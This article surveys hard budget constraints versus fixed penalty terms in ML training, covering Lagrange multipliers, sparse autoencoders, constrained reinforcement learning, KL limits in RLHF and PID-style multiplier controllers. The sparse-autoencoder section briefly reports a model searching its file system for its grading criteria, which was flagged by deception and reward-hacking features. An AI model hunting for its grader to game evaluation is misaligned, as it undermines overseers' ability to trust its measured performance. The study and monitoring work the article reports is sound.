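# Hard budget constraints and soft penalties in alignment training

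## Two ways to limit a quantity during training

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. (Work on agents usually maximizes a reward instead, which is equivalent to minimizing its negative.) Developers often want to limit a second quantity during training, such as the number of internal features a model uses at once, the damage a robot does, or how far a language model has drifted from its starting version. They can set a maximum, called a budget, and look for the best model that stays within it. Or they can add a penalty to the loss, equal to the quantity times a chosen weight, so that training trades off the quantity against the original loss. Researchers disagree about which method gives more predictable control over the properties that matter for AI safety.

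In symbols, the constrained problem is

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b

and the problem with a fixed penalty is

minimise f(x) + c · g(x).

Here x stands for everything that training can adjust, f for the loss and g for the quantity to hold down. The budget b is in the same units as g, such as features or collisions. The developer chooses the penalty coefficient c before training, and it sets how much extra loss to accept for one unit less of g. In *Position*, which argues for constraints, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) accept only feasible models, those that meet every stated budget, as solutions. They rule out any model that exceeds its budget, however low its loss. The penalised problem does not contain b, so it sets no limit on g and only adds a larger penalty as g grows.

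### A worked example

Suppose the loss is (x − 3)², which is smallest at x = 3, but we want x to be at most 1. A hard constraint of x ≤ 1 gives x = 1, because the loss falls as x rises towards 3 and the constraint rules out values above 1. Adding a fixed penalty of 4x gives the same answer, because the total loss, (x − 3)² + 4x, has slope 2(x − 3) + 4, which is zero at x = 1.

If the 3 changes to a 5, as might happen with a new dataset or a larger model, the constraint still gives x = 1. The same penalty gives x = 3, three times the intended limit, and the coefficient would have to be 8 to restore x = 1. The table also includes a loss whose minimum is already within the budget.

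| Loss | Result with x ≤ 1 | Result with penalty 4x | Coefficient that would match the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 3)² | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (x − 5)² | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| (x − 0.5)² | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

A penalty fixes the rate at which the quantity trades off against the loss and lets the quantity vary, while a budget does the reverse. With the budget, the change from 3 to 5 raises the loss at the solution from 4 to 16. With the penalty, the loss stays at 4 and x rises by 2. The penalty's result is a failure if x ≤ 1 is a requirement, but someone who only wanted x to be fairly small, and cares about the loss, may well prefer it.

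The last row shows a different fault. The loss is lowest at x = 0.5, which is inside the budget, so the constraint has no effect, but the penalty still applies to every unit and lowers x to −1.5. A rectified penalty, which applies only to the part above the budget, fixes this but doesn't prevent the overshoot. At a rate of 4 per unit of excess, training on the loss (x − 5)² still ends at x = 3.

### When the two agree

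In each row of the table, some penalty coefficient gives the same answer as the constraint. This holds for convex problems in general, under a mild condition. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Ramirez and colleagues explain that if the loss f and the limited quantity g are both convex, and a point x* solves the constrained problem with an optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*, then x* also minimises f + λ*g. The Lagrange multiplier is therefore the penalty coefficient that matches the budget. Training can also search for this coefficient by raising it while the model is over budget and lowering it while the model is under budget. Machine learning papers also call this changing coefficient a Lagrange multiplier.

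Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that a convex problem is sure to have such a multiplier if some point lies strictly inside the limit, as x = 0 does in the example. They also show that where the best achievable loss varies smoothly with the budget, the multiplier is the rate at which that loss falls as the budget loosens. Raising the limit in the example from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss in the first row from 4 to 3.61, a drop close to 4 × 0.1, and in the second row from 16 to 15.21, a drop close to 8 × 0.1. Where the limit has slack, as in the third row, loosening it doesn't lower the loss and the multiplier is zero. So the right coefficient depends on both the loss and the limit, and a developer has no general way to determine it before solving the problem.

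Two recent papers prove versions of this equivalence for language models, where the limited quantity is a KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) considers a limit on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers may be from a target mix. If the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the unrestricted optimum's distance from the target, some penalty has the same unique optimum as the limit, and that optimum is exactly at the limit. A larger tolerance needs no penalty, because the unrestricted optimum already satisfies it. A finite penalty generally cannot achieve a tolerance of exactly zero.

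*LEGO-OPD* (2026) finds a similar limit at the other end, where budgets are large. Its method tilts a model's word probabilities towards higher reward, and a coefficient sets the strength of the tilt. Each attainable KL budget corresponds to exactly one coefficient. Even an unlimited tilt, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring words, produces only a finite KL divergence, so no coefficient can use up a larger budget.

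Both proofs assume that training chooses the output probabilities directly. In practice it chooses network weights, and the problem is not convex in those weights, so there may be no coefficient that makes the penalty equivalent to the constraint.

### Three quantities

The first case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for reading a model's internal activations. Single neurons tend to respond to unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Training has to limit L0, the number of features with non-zero activation on a given input. A count is awkward to optimise directly, so the usual loss, given in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is the squared reconstruction error plus a coefficient times L1, the sum of the activations' absolute sizes.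 *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that this penalty also pushes every active feature towards zero, whatever its true strength. In the worked example, a lone feature of true strength 3 comes out as 1 under an L1 coefficient of 4. Sparsity matters because it leaves fewer units to analyse when explaining a behaviour, as *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) observes, and safety checks have begun to rely on such features. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to flag transcripts during training. For instance, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the files that held its grading criteria.

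Unsafe cost is the oldest of the three concerns. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and some errors can cause damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product and might damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is feasible if the expected total of each cost stays at or below its limit, with later costs usually discounted a little. The agent seeks the feasible policy with the highest reward. Safety depends directly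 on the cost, provided that the cost function records the harm, because a policy that maximises reward alone will cause any amount of damage that raises the reward.

The third quantity is how far a language model moves from its starting point during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, fit a reward model to data on which responses people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on the reward model. That score is at best a proxy for what people want, and if training pushes it too far, the responses get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. The usual safeguard is to keep the model near its starting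 point, with the distance measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave only the better half of its former responses, in unchanged proportions, would have moved 0.69 nats, and one that gave only the best hundredth would have moved 4.6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reason to stay close, which is that the starting model is already fluent, tends to follow instructions and has learned what a reasonable response looks like.

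The same budget in nats can have different consequences for different models, even though the unit is clear. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained language models from the Pythia family without a term that ties the model to its starting point. At 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, KL divergence grew roughly linearly with no immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion, similar divergences coincided with severe overoptimisation.

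### Four strengths of "hard"

A "hard" limit is one that a model must not exceed. Methods described as enforcing hard limits range from those that guarantee the limit on every input to those that only meet it on average by the end of training.

The strongest way to limit a quantity is to build the limit into the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses an activation function called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. If k is 50, no input can activate more than 50 features, so the limit doesn't need to be tested. TopK also removes the L1 term from the loss, along with the need to tune its coefficient. A popular variant limits only the average number of active features. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to find where two language models differ in performance, pools the activations from a batch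 of N inputs and keeps the N × k largest. The average is then k, but one input may use 200 features while others use ten. Ramirez and colleagues mention other ways to build in a limit, such as projecting each update back into the permitted region. These methods need a problem with convenient structure. The harm an agent causes, for example, depends partly on how its surroundings respond, which an activation function can't control.

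A weaker kind of hardness applies the limit at every update during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, estimates at each step how the next policy's cost will differ from the current one's, and looks for the best nearby policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. Estimates can be wrong, so the guarantee has a margin. If d is the limit, the next policy's expected cost is at most

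d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ caps the size of the step, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from acting once by the new policy instead of the old. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the margin comes to about 1,400 times ε. This is a worst case, and actual overshoots may be far smaller, but it is a long way from a promise that the cost will stay under d. The same paper derives a stricter update that does make that promise, given a feasible starting policy, and sets it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical. For settings such as healthcare and planetary exploration, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asks for more: its constraints must hold with probability one, even during training.

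Most methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier aim only for the model to meet the limit on average by the end of training, and even this can fail. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained coding models that may ask the user clarifying questions, using a multiplier to enforce a budget on the mean number of questions per episode. At budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, the multiplier rose early and settled at a positive value, as theory suggests for an active limit. At a budget of zero, training did not reach the limit within its 80 iterations, and the one run at 0.25 exceeded the limit at test time. Budgets above 1 never constrained the model.

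A limit on average cost also allows individual episodes to go far over it. An agent with an average budget of 1 per episode can run 99 episodes with no cost and then one with a cost of 100. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, from a cap on expected total cost to a cap that must hold with probability one at every time step. One of them limits the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. That probability is difficult to optimise directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is always at least as large.

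*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and flying robots, takes this route. It sets the costs so that, without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero also keeps the probability of any unsafe state at or below a chosen δ. The reverse does not hold. Suppose one episode in a hundred contains 50 unsafe steps and the rest contain none. The probability of an unsafe episode is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, so the policy meets a 1% cap on the probability and exceeds a cap of 0.01 on the expected number. The limit on the average is stricter here but was laxer in the example of the 99 harmless episodes, so a cost limit needs to specify which random quantity it applies to.

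Finally, a developer can leave the objective unchanged and stop the run when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) abandons a trial if its KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row, which limits how fast the model drifts but not how far. A rule based on the size of the divergence can stop a run at the wrong time. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), ordinary RLHF runs overshot in KL divergence and then came partway back, so such a rule could have ended them during the overshoot.

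A cautious limit can lose much of the available reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule from an assumed bound on how much the proxy reward differs from the true reward. In small simulated environments, the rule prevented overoptimisation in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller where the proxy was close to the true reward.

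## The case for stating the limit as a constraint

Deep learning researchers usually handle a requirement by adding a penalty to the loss, which *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls the "de facto default". Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong choice when the requirement is non-negotiable, as safety levels and fairness limits can be. They give three reasons. The penalised problem can have different solutions from the constrained one, so there may be no penalty coefficient that produces the model the developer wants. Even if one exists, finding it takes repeated training runs. And a penalty lets training trade the requirement away for better performance.

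Ramirez and colleagues argued against penalised approaches in general in an earlier version of their paper. In the May 2026 revision, they argue only against weighted sums whose weights the developer fixes before training. This excludes coefficients that change during training, such as the Lagrange multiplier they recommend.

### A problem that no coefficient solves

For convex problems, under a mild condition, some fixed coefficient always matches the budget. Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with one variable to show how this can fail without convexity:

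minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2.

The budget ε is between 0 and 1. As x goes from 0 to π/2, the loss, cos x, falls from 1 to 0, and the quantity the budget limits, sin x, rises from 0 to 1. Lowering the loss therefore always uses more of the budget, so the best permitted x is the largest one, x* = arcsin ε. With a budget of 0.5, x* is π/6, or 30 degrees, and the loss is about 0.87.

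The penalised version minimises

P(x) = cos x + c · sin x.

The second derivative of P is −cos x − c · sin x, which is negative throughout this range for any positive c. P is therefore concave, so its minimum is at one of the two ends of the range. P equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the budget. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the budget but has the highest loss in the range. If c equals 1, both ends are minima. No value of c puts the minimum at 30 degrees or any other point between the ends.

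Knowing the optimal Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. The multiplier λ* is the coefficient that makes the slope of P zero at x*. Setting −sin x* + λ* cos x* to zero gives

λ* = ε / √(1 − ε²),

which is about 0.58 for a budget of 0.5. But the slope is also zero at the top of an arch, and that is where x* lies. With c = 0.58, P is about 1.15 at x*, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2. The constrained solution is the worst point in the range for the penalised loss, and the best point, π/2, has sin x at twice its budget. If training takes small downhill steps, the result depends on where it starts. From below 30 degrees it slides to 0, and from above 30 degrees it slides to π/2.

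*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) explains the same failure geometrically. Suppose we plot every pair of losses that a model can achieve, with one loss on each axis. The Pareto front is the set of pairs where neither loss can improve without the other getting worse. The weighted sum of the losses is a tilted plane over the plot, and training is like a pebble rolling down it. Changing the coefficient only changes the tilt. If the front bulges towards the corner where both losses are low, the pebble stops at a point that moves smoothly along the front as the tilt changes. If the front bulges away from that corner, the pebble rolls to one end or the other. The front in the cosine example is a quarter circle, which bulges away.

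In their toy problem, Degrave and Korshunova kept the two losses and the training method the same and changed only how the model's parameters determine its outputs. Varying the coefficient gave a full range of trade-offs with one model, but only two clusters of solutions with the other, each ignoring one of the losses. Convexity of the losses in the model's outputs is therefore not enough, because the shape of the Pareto front also depends on what the parameters can achieve. They regard proving that a neural network's front has the right shape as hopeless.

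They add that most real fronts probably have both kinds of curve, so a small change in the coefficient can make the result jump between parts of the front. Researchers can easily miss this because they usually plot the total loss over training and seldom plot the two losses against each other. As a result, a coefficient that can't work looks like one that needs more tuning.

In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova say that a setting developers have to choose should have a meaning of its own, so that a developer can pick the right value at the first attempt, and that each point on the front should be reachable with some value of the setting. A budget can meet both requirements if the training method can find the constrained solution. Computing the optimal multiplier in advance and holding it fixed, which they say many papers do, failed on the front that bulges away, and in some runs the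 limit had no effect. A cruder method, which reduces the limited quantity whenever it is over budget and otherwise reduces only the main loss, worked on both fronts. It suits ordinary training poorly, because training estimates both quantities from small random batches of data, and a batch can be over the limit when the whole dataset is not.

The cosine example proves that a matching coefficient may not exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real networks. It also doesn't rule out every fixed penalty. With a budget of 0.5, a rectified penalty has its minimum at exactly 30 degrees for any coefficient above about 1.73.

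### The cost of finding a coefficient

The evidence on tuning comes from networks that learn to switch off some of their own parts. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) attached gates to groups of parameters, so that closing a gate removes its group from the network. They then searched for a penalty coefficient that would leave half of the gates open in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They needed at least six complete training runs to get within one percentage point of that target.

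Ramirez and colleagues repeated one of these searches. They started with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, trained with their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and kept halving the interval that contained the target.

| Training run | Penalty coefficient | Gates left open |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting point | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| High starting point | 1 | 25.3% |
| Search step 1 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
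| Search step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Search step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Search step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Search step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took five runs, or seven counting the two starting points. Ramirez and colleagues say that a constrained method needs one run, citing experiments by Gallego-Posada and colleagues. Both searches were easier because they started with coefficients already known to lie on either side of the target.

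How much this matters depends on how close to the budget the developer needs to be. Three of the seven runs had fewer than half of their gates open, and the run that ended the search is slightly over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues kept searching because closing too many gates can harm performance. But training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so the extra sparsity did no visible harm on this task. The search also found coefficients that gave results close to the target on both sides, so this is evidence that tuning takes effort, not that a suitable coefficient doesn't exist.

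Gallego-Posada and colleagues found that the penalty coefficient was harder to tune for a larger image classifier, a ResNet18 trained on TinyImageNet. More than 80% of the gates stayed open across several orders of magnitude of the coefficient, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. A developer who wanted 60% would have had little guidance in choosing a coefficient, whereas the constrained runs came close to a wide range of targets.

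Gallego-Posada and colleagues also tested constraints on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, with a network of 25.5 million parameters. When they capped the share of open gates across the whole network at 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the trained models had 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3% of their gates open. When they applied the same caps to each of the 48 layers separately, the shares across the whole network were 90.6%, 70.4%, 50.7% and 31.4%. The constraints controlled the share well, and nobody could realistically tune 48 penalty coefficients by hand. Still, all eight results are over the cap, so none of these models is feasible under the strict definition. The researchers reset the multiplier to zero as soon as a model meets its cap, and they acknowledge that this can leave the model slightly over.

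The ImageNet experiment compared the constraints with pruning rather than penalties. Pruning removes the weakest parts of a trained network and meets any target by design. With layer-by-layer caps of 50% and 30%, the constrained networks made fewer errors than the pruned ones, even after the pruned networks had 20 further passes through the data. At 30%, the error rate was 31.7% for the constrained network and 34.7% for the pruned one. At 90% and 70%, the pruned networks did slightly better.

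The cap controls only the quantity it is set on. With half the gates open across the whole network, 42% of the parameters and 58% of the arithmetic operations remained. Part of the reason is that closing a gate in one layer also removes the parameters in the next layer that use its output. If 80% of the gates are open in one layer and 70% in the next, only 56% of the second layer's parameters remain. A developer who needs to limit computation should therefore cap the number of arithmetic operations rather than the number of open gates.

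### Choosing a step size instead

The constrained method also has a setting to tune, the multiplier's step size, a kind of learning rate. At each update, the multiplier changes by this step size times how far the model is over or under its budget. If the step size is too small, training may end before the model gets down to the budget, and if it is too large, the model may drop well below it.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that it is better to have to tune the multiplier's learning rate than a fixed penalty coefficient. With a poor coefficient, training solves the wrong problem, and even perfect optimisation can't correct that. With a poor learning rate, the problem is still the right one, though training may solve it badly. The multiplier's update rule includes the budget, so at any step size above zero the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the model is over budget, and more training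 can make up for a step size that is too small.

They test this on a classification task that requires the model to put at least 70% of examples in class 0. Half the examples belong to each of two classes, so a model that meets the requirement can be at most 80% accurate. In the version of the experiment with full tables, they try the same twenty values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes.

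Fourteen of the coefficients had almost no effect, and the model put about half of the examples in class 0. Five were so strong that the model put nearly all of them in class 0, which reduced accuracy to about 50%. Only a coefficient of 2.15 gave a result in between, with 76% in class 0 and 74% accuracy. When used as step sizes, fifteen of the twenty values gave a share within a quarter of a percentage point of 70% and an accuracy of about 80%. These fifteen ranged from about 0.002 to 100. The five that failed were the smallest values, including zero, which switches the constraint off.

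The comparison somewhat favors constraints. Each coefficient was about twice the one before, so the sweep had nothing between 1 and 2.15, and a finer search might have come closer to 70%. The two methods also used different information. The share of examples in class 0 is based on a count, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the penalty had to use the average predicted probability of class 0. The constrained method used that probability to adjust the model but the real count to adjust the multiplier. Being able to use the count is an advantage of multipliers, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

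These experiments are also very small. The digit network has two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, and the 70% task uses a linear classifier on synthetic data with 100 points per class. Even the ImageNet network is far smaller than a modern language model. The experiments also share authors with the position paper.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) provides some evidence from language models, although its method selects among answers and doesn't retrain the model. The method samples several answers from a Llama or Qwen model and picks the one with the highest helpfulness minus a coefficient times harmfulness. Average harm exceeded the limit when the coefficient was below a certain value, and the answers were less helpful than the limit allowed when it was above that value. A fixed coefficient at that value met the limit with the most helpfulness,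 so the only difficulty here was finding the value, which the method estimates.

The multiplier adds little overhead. It requires one extra number for each limit, and its update uses a measurement that training needs anyway. Ramirez and colleagues call the overhead negligible as long as there are far fewer limits than model parameters.

### Carrying a budget to a new model

A developer who has found a good coefficient for one model may need a different one for the next. In the earlier worked example, moving the 3 to a 5 doubled the coefficient needed. Ramirez and colleagues argue that coefficients rarely transfer between architectures or datasets, whereas a cap of half the gates means the same thing in a network of any size.

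The difference between penalties and constraints grows when the developer adds a second requirement. Every coefficient affects every limited quantity, so a new penalty can push an earlier quantity off its target, and the developer may have to retune all the coefficients together. The simple halving search no longer works either, because it relies on one quantity falling steadily as one coefficient rises. With constraints, the developer writes down the new budget and leaves the old ones unchanged, although the new problem may be harder to solve or may have no solution.

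The argument is stronger for budgets than for the whole method, because Ramirez and colleagues only hypothesise that a good step size for the multiplier carries over from small models to large ones. If it does, developers could tune it with less compute. Even when a budget means the same thing across model sizes, its effects can differ, as with KL divergence in the Pythia models.

### Requirements that soften

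The third argument is that a constraint makes meeting the limit part of what counts as success. Suppose the limit is 50% of gates and a constrained run ends at 54%. The run has failed, because the problem excludes that model. A penalised run that produces the same network may have minimised its objective perfectly, so someone has to notice that 54% is too high and train again. Ramirez and colleagues expect that when developers have several limits to balance, the effort of tuning may lead them to accept a model that breaks one of them.

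A careful developer can avoid this by writing down the budget, training with a penalty, and rejecting any model that measures over the limit. The penalty is then only a way of searching for a model, and the requirement is still hard. A constraint does not stop anyone from raising an inconvenient budget, but it makes the change easier for other people to see. In the gate search, lowering the coefficient from 0.274 to 0.221 took the network from 46.9% to 50.5%, across the limit, which no one could tell from the coefficients alone. Anyone who reads the settings can see that a cap has changed from 50% to 51%. The argument for a constraint therefore depends less on what training can achieve than on whether developers can relax a safety requirement without themselves or anyone else noticing.

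### Where the case is weaker

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to requirements with a meaningful threshold. If a developer only prefers less of something, any budget will be partly arbitrary, and they recommend methods designed to balance several objectives. Even for a real requirement, the right level may be unclear. A budget that is too tight may leave no feasible model, while one that is too loose may barely enforce the property, and in a non-convex problem it is often hard to tell whether the budget is too tight or too loose. Factory operators may know how many collisions they can accept, but a developer has much less basis for choosing a limit on KL divergence in nats. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

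Constrained problems can also be harder to optimise. The simplest multiplier method fails on the cosine example because x and the multiplier keep overshooting and never settle. Ramirez and colleagues solved it with a damped version of the update, which adds another setting to choose. They say that even choosing the ordinary step size remains a burden, and they call for methods that set it automatically.

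*PENEX* (2025) compares penalised and constrained forms of a loss for training neural network classifiers, and the penalised form worked better. The researchers tried two methods for solving the constrained form, including an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. Both methods could train a network, but they reached worse solutions than the penalised form, were less stable and needed at least one more setting tuned. The constraint was only a means to accuracy on new data, so missing it mattered less than missing a safety limit would. But the result still counts against any general claim that constraints are easier to tune.

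## The case for a coefficient that adjusts itself

Even when the developer has a budget in mind, gradient descent needs a coefficient that weights the limited quantity relative to the loss. With Lagrangian methods, the developer sets the budget and training finds the coefficient, so these methods fall between built-in limits and fixed penalties. The drawback is that the coefficient changes during training, and much of the research is about keeping it from swinging too far.

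### From a budget to a min-max problem

In the notation used so far, a Lagrangian method looks for

min over x, max over λ ≥ 0, of f(x) + λ · (g(x) − b).

If a model is over budget, g(x) − b is positive, so the total f(x) + λ(g(x) − b) grows without limit as λ increases. If the model is within budget, the total is largest at λ = 0, where it equals the ordinary loss f(x). The model with the lowest worst-case total over all λ ≥ 0 therefore solves the constrained problem.

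Training approximates this by taking turns. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe the usual loop:

1. Measure g on the current model.
2. Add η · (g − b) to the multiplier, where η is the step size, and reset the multiplier to zero if the result is negative.
3. Hold the multiplier fixed and take one gradient step on f + λg.
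4. Go back to the first step.

The table shows how the multiplier changes for a reinforcement learning agent with a cost limit of 25. The limit, the step size of 0.035 and the first cost of 50 come from SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library. The later costs are invented, and the multiplier starts at 0 instead of SafePO's 0.001.

| Update | Measured cost | Over or under the limit | Change in multiplier | Multiplier |
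|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +25 | +0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | +0.525 | 1.400 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | +0.175 | 1.575 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1.575 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | −0.175 | 1.400 |
| 6 | 16 | −9 | −0.315 | 1.085 |
| 7 | 15 | −10 | −0.350 | 0.735 |
| 8 | 18 | −7 | −0.245 | 0.490 |

Suppose a multiplier of 1.0 would hold the cost at its limit of 25. When the cost first reaches 25, at update 4, the multiplier is at its peak of 1.575, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier starts to fall only after the cost drops below the limit, and it doesn't fall below 1.0 until update 7. By then the cost is 15. The cost starts to rise again, but the multiplier keeps falling while the cost is under 25, so it will be too low when the cost gets back to 25, and the cost will rise past the limit.

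As long as the multiplier hasn't hit zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the running total of excess cost. At this step size, it takes about 28.6 units of excess to raise the multiplier from 0 to 1.0. The plain method therefore goes over budget early in training unless the developer starts with a higher multiplier. In SafePO's own code, the multiplier would rise more slowly than in the table because the code uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. The first update would add about 0.035 whether the cost was 26 or 50, but the multiplier would still lag behind the cost.

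### The multiplier as a controller

Cruise control follows this pattern when it measures a car's speed, compares it with a set value and adjusts the throttle. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that the plain multiplier update is integral control, which sets the input from the accumulated error. A poorly tuned integral controller oscillates a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls, and they saw the multiplier lag the cost in the same way in their training runs.

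They added the two other terms of a standard PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of excess, and ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost is falling. The developer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_D is zero and K_P is 0.1, a cost of 20 against a limit of 25 immediately lowers the coefficient by 0.5. The plain update in the table would need three rounds at that cost to lower it as much. In the equations of motion, the proportional term acts like extra friction on a swinging weight. The derivative term raises the coefficient while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, which slows the rise and gives anyone monitoring the agent more time to step in.

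Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) described penalties in the same control terms in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*. A squared penalty on the excess is proportional control with no integral term. Its pressure falls to zero as the model reaches the limit, so if the model needs any pressure to stay there, it settles above the limit. A larger penalty narrows the gap but makes training oscillate. An integral term removes the gap because the running total of the excess can stay positive when the current excess is zero.

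Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the plain multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments. A larger step size reduced the swings but also the reward, because noise in the measured cost then made the multiplier jump between extremes. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of step sizes. At step sizes below 0.1, it also reduced the total excess cost over training in all four environments where they compared it. In 2020, they described the results as a new state of the art for the benchmark.

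Peng and colleagues found a failure that damping alone doesn't fix. Suppose an agent must be safe with probability 99.9%. If its current policy is safe half the time, one update adds 0.499 to the running total. A perfectly safe policy exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, so undoing that one update takes 499 more, during which the agent is far too cautious. They prevent this by not adding to the total while the shortfall is large and adding at a reduced rate while it is moderate.

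Their method met required safety levels of 90% and 99.9% in a simulation of one car following another. Squared penalties with weights of 12 and 80 failed to meet either level. The plain multiplier roughly met the requirements, but it oscillated at the 90% level and earned less reward than their method. They then varied the settings at the 90% level, including each gain over a sixteenfold range. Average safety stayed close to the target, between 88.2% and 91.6%, but six of the thirteen settings were below 90%.

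### The augmented Lagrangian

Optimisation researchers had a different cure for oscillation decades earlier. The augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty on the excess, with a strength q. When the model takes a gradient step, its effective coefficient is

max(0, λ + q · (g − b)).

This is an accumulated term plus a proportional one, as in a PID controller without the derivative term. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that if the constraint is an equality, the two methods take the model through exactly the same sequence of parameters, given equal strengths and suitable starting values. For a limit such as g ≤ b, they prove that the sequences can differ but both methods settle at the same solutions under standard conditions.

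The squared term also deals with the cosine problem, where every fixed coefficient failed because the solution lies at the top of an arch. The term adds upward curvature there, and for a budget of 0.5, any q above about 1.54 turns the arch into a dip. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show more generally that for a large enough q, every well-behaved local solution becomes a point where training can settle. The method therefore reaches solutions that a plain multiplier cannot.

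A developer can't calculate the necessary q in advance, because it depends on the solution. Setting q very high to be safe makes the problem badly conditioned and may slow training. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien conclude that q needs tuning, possibly with a schedule that raises it when violations fail to shrink.

Their equivalence also requires one model update per multiplier update. With several model updates, it holds only for the first, and they recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. They say their theory explains the damping that Stooke and colleagues observed, but those experiments made multiple policy updates per multiplier update, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

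### A controller that estimates disturbances

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID gains are fragile and rarely carry over between tasks. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which changes the update in two ways. First, an observer estimates how much of the change in cost comes from things the multiplier doesn't control, such as noise and the agent's own learning, and the controller compensates for it. Second, the controller follows a target that starts at the agent's current cost and slides smoothly down to the limit. If the cost starts out steady at 50, the limit is 25 and the sliding speed is 0.1 per update, the target is about 43 after ten updates, 35 after twenty and 26 after fifty. The method deliberately permits some early violation to avoid building up an oversized multiplier.

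They compared three kinds of multiplier with four learning algorithms. The table gives results for RacecarGoal, in which a simulated car must reach a goal without entering hazards. Each cell shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit of 25, followed by the average cost over training.

| Learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9%, 54.2 | 72.3%, 49.0 | 47.1%, 30.1 |
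| TRPO | 64.3%, 43.7 | 49.3%, 30.9 | 34.0%, 22.0 |
| DDPG | 71.4%, 40.8 | 72.1%, 40.3 | 68.4%, 39.4 |
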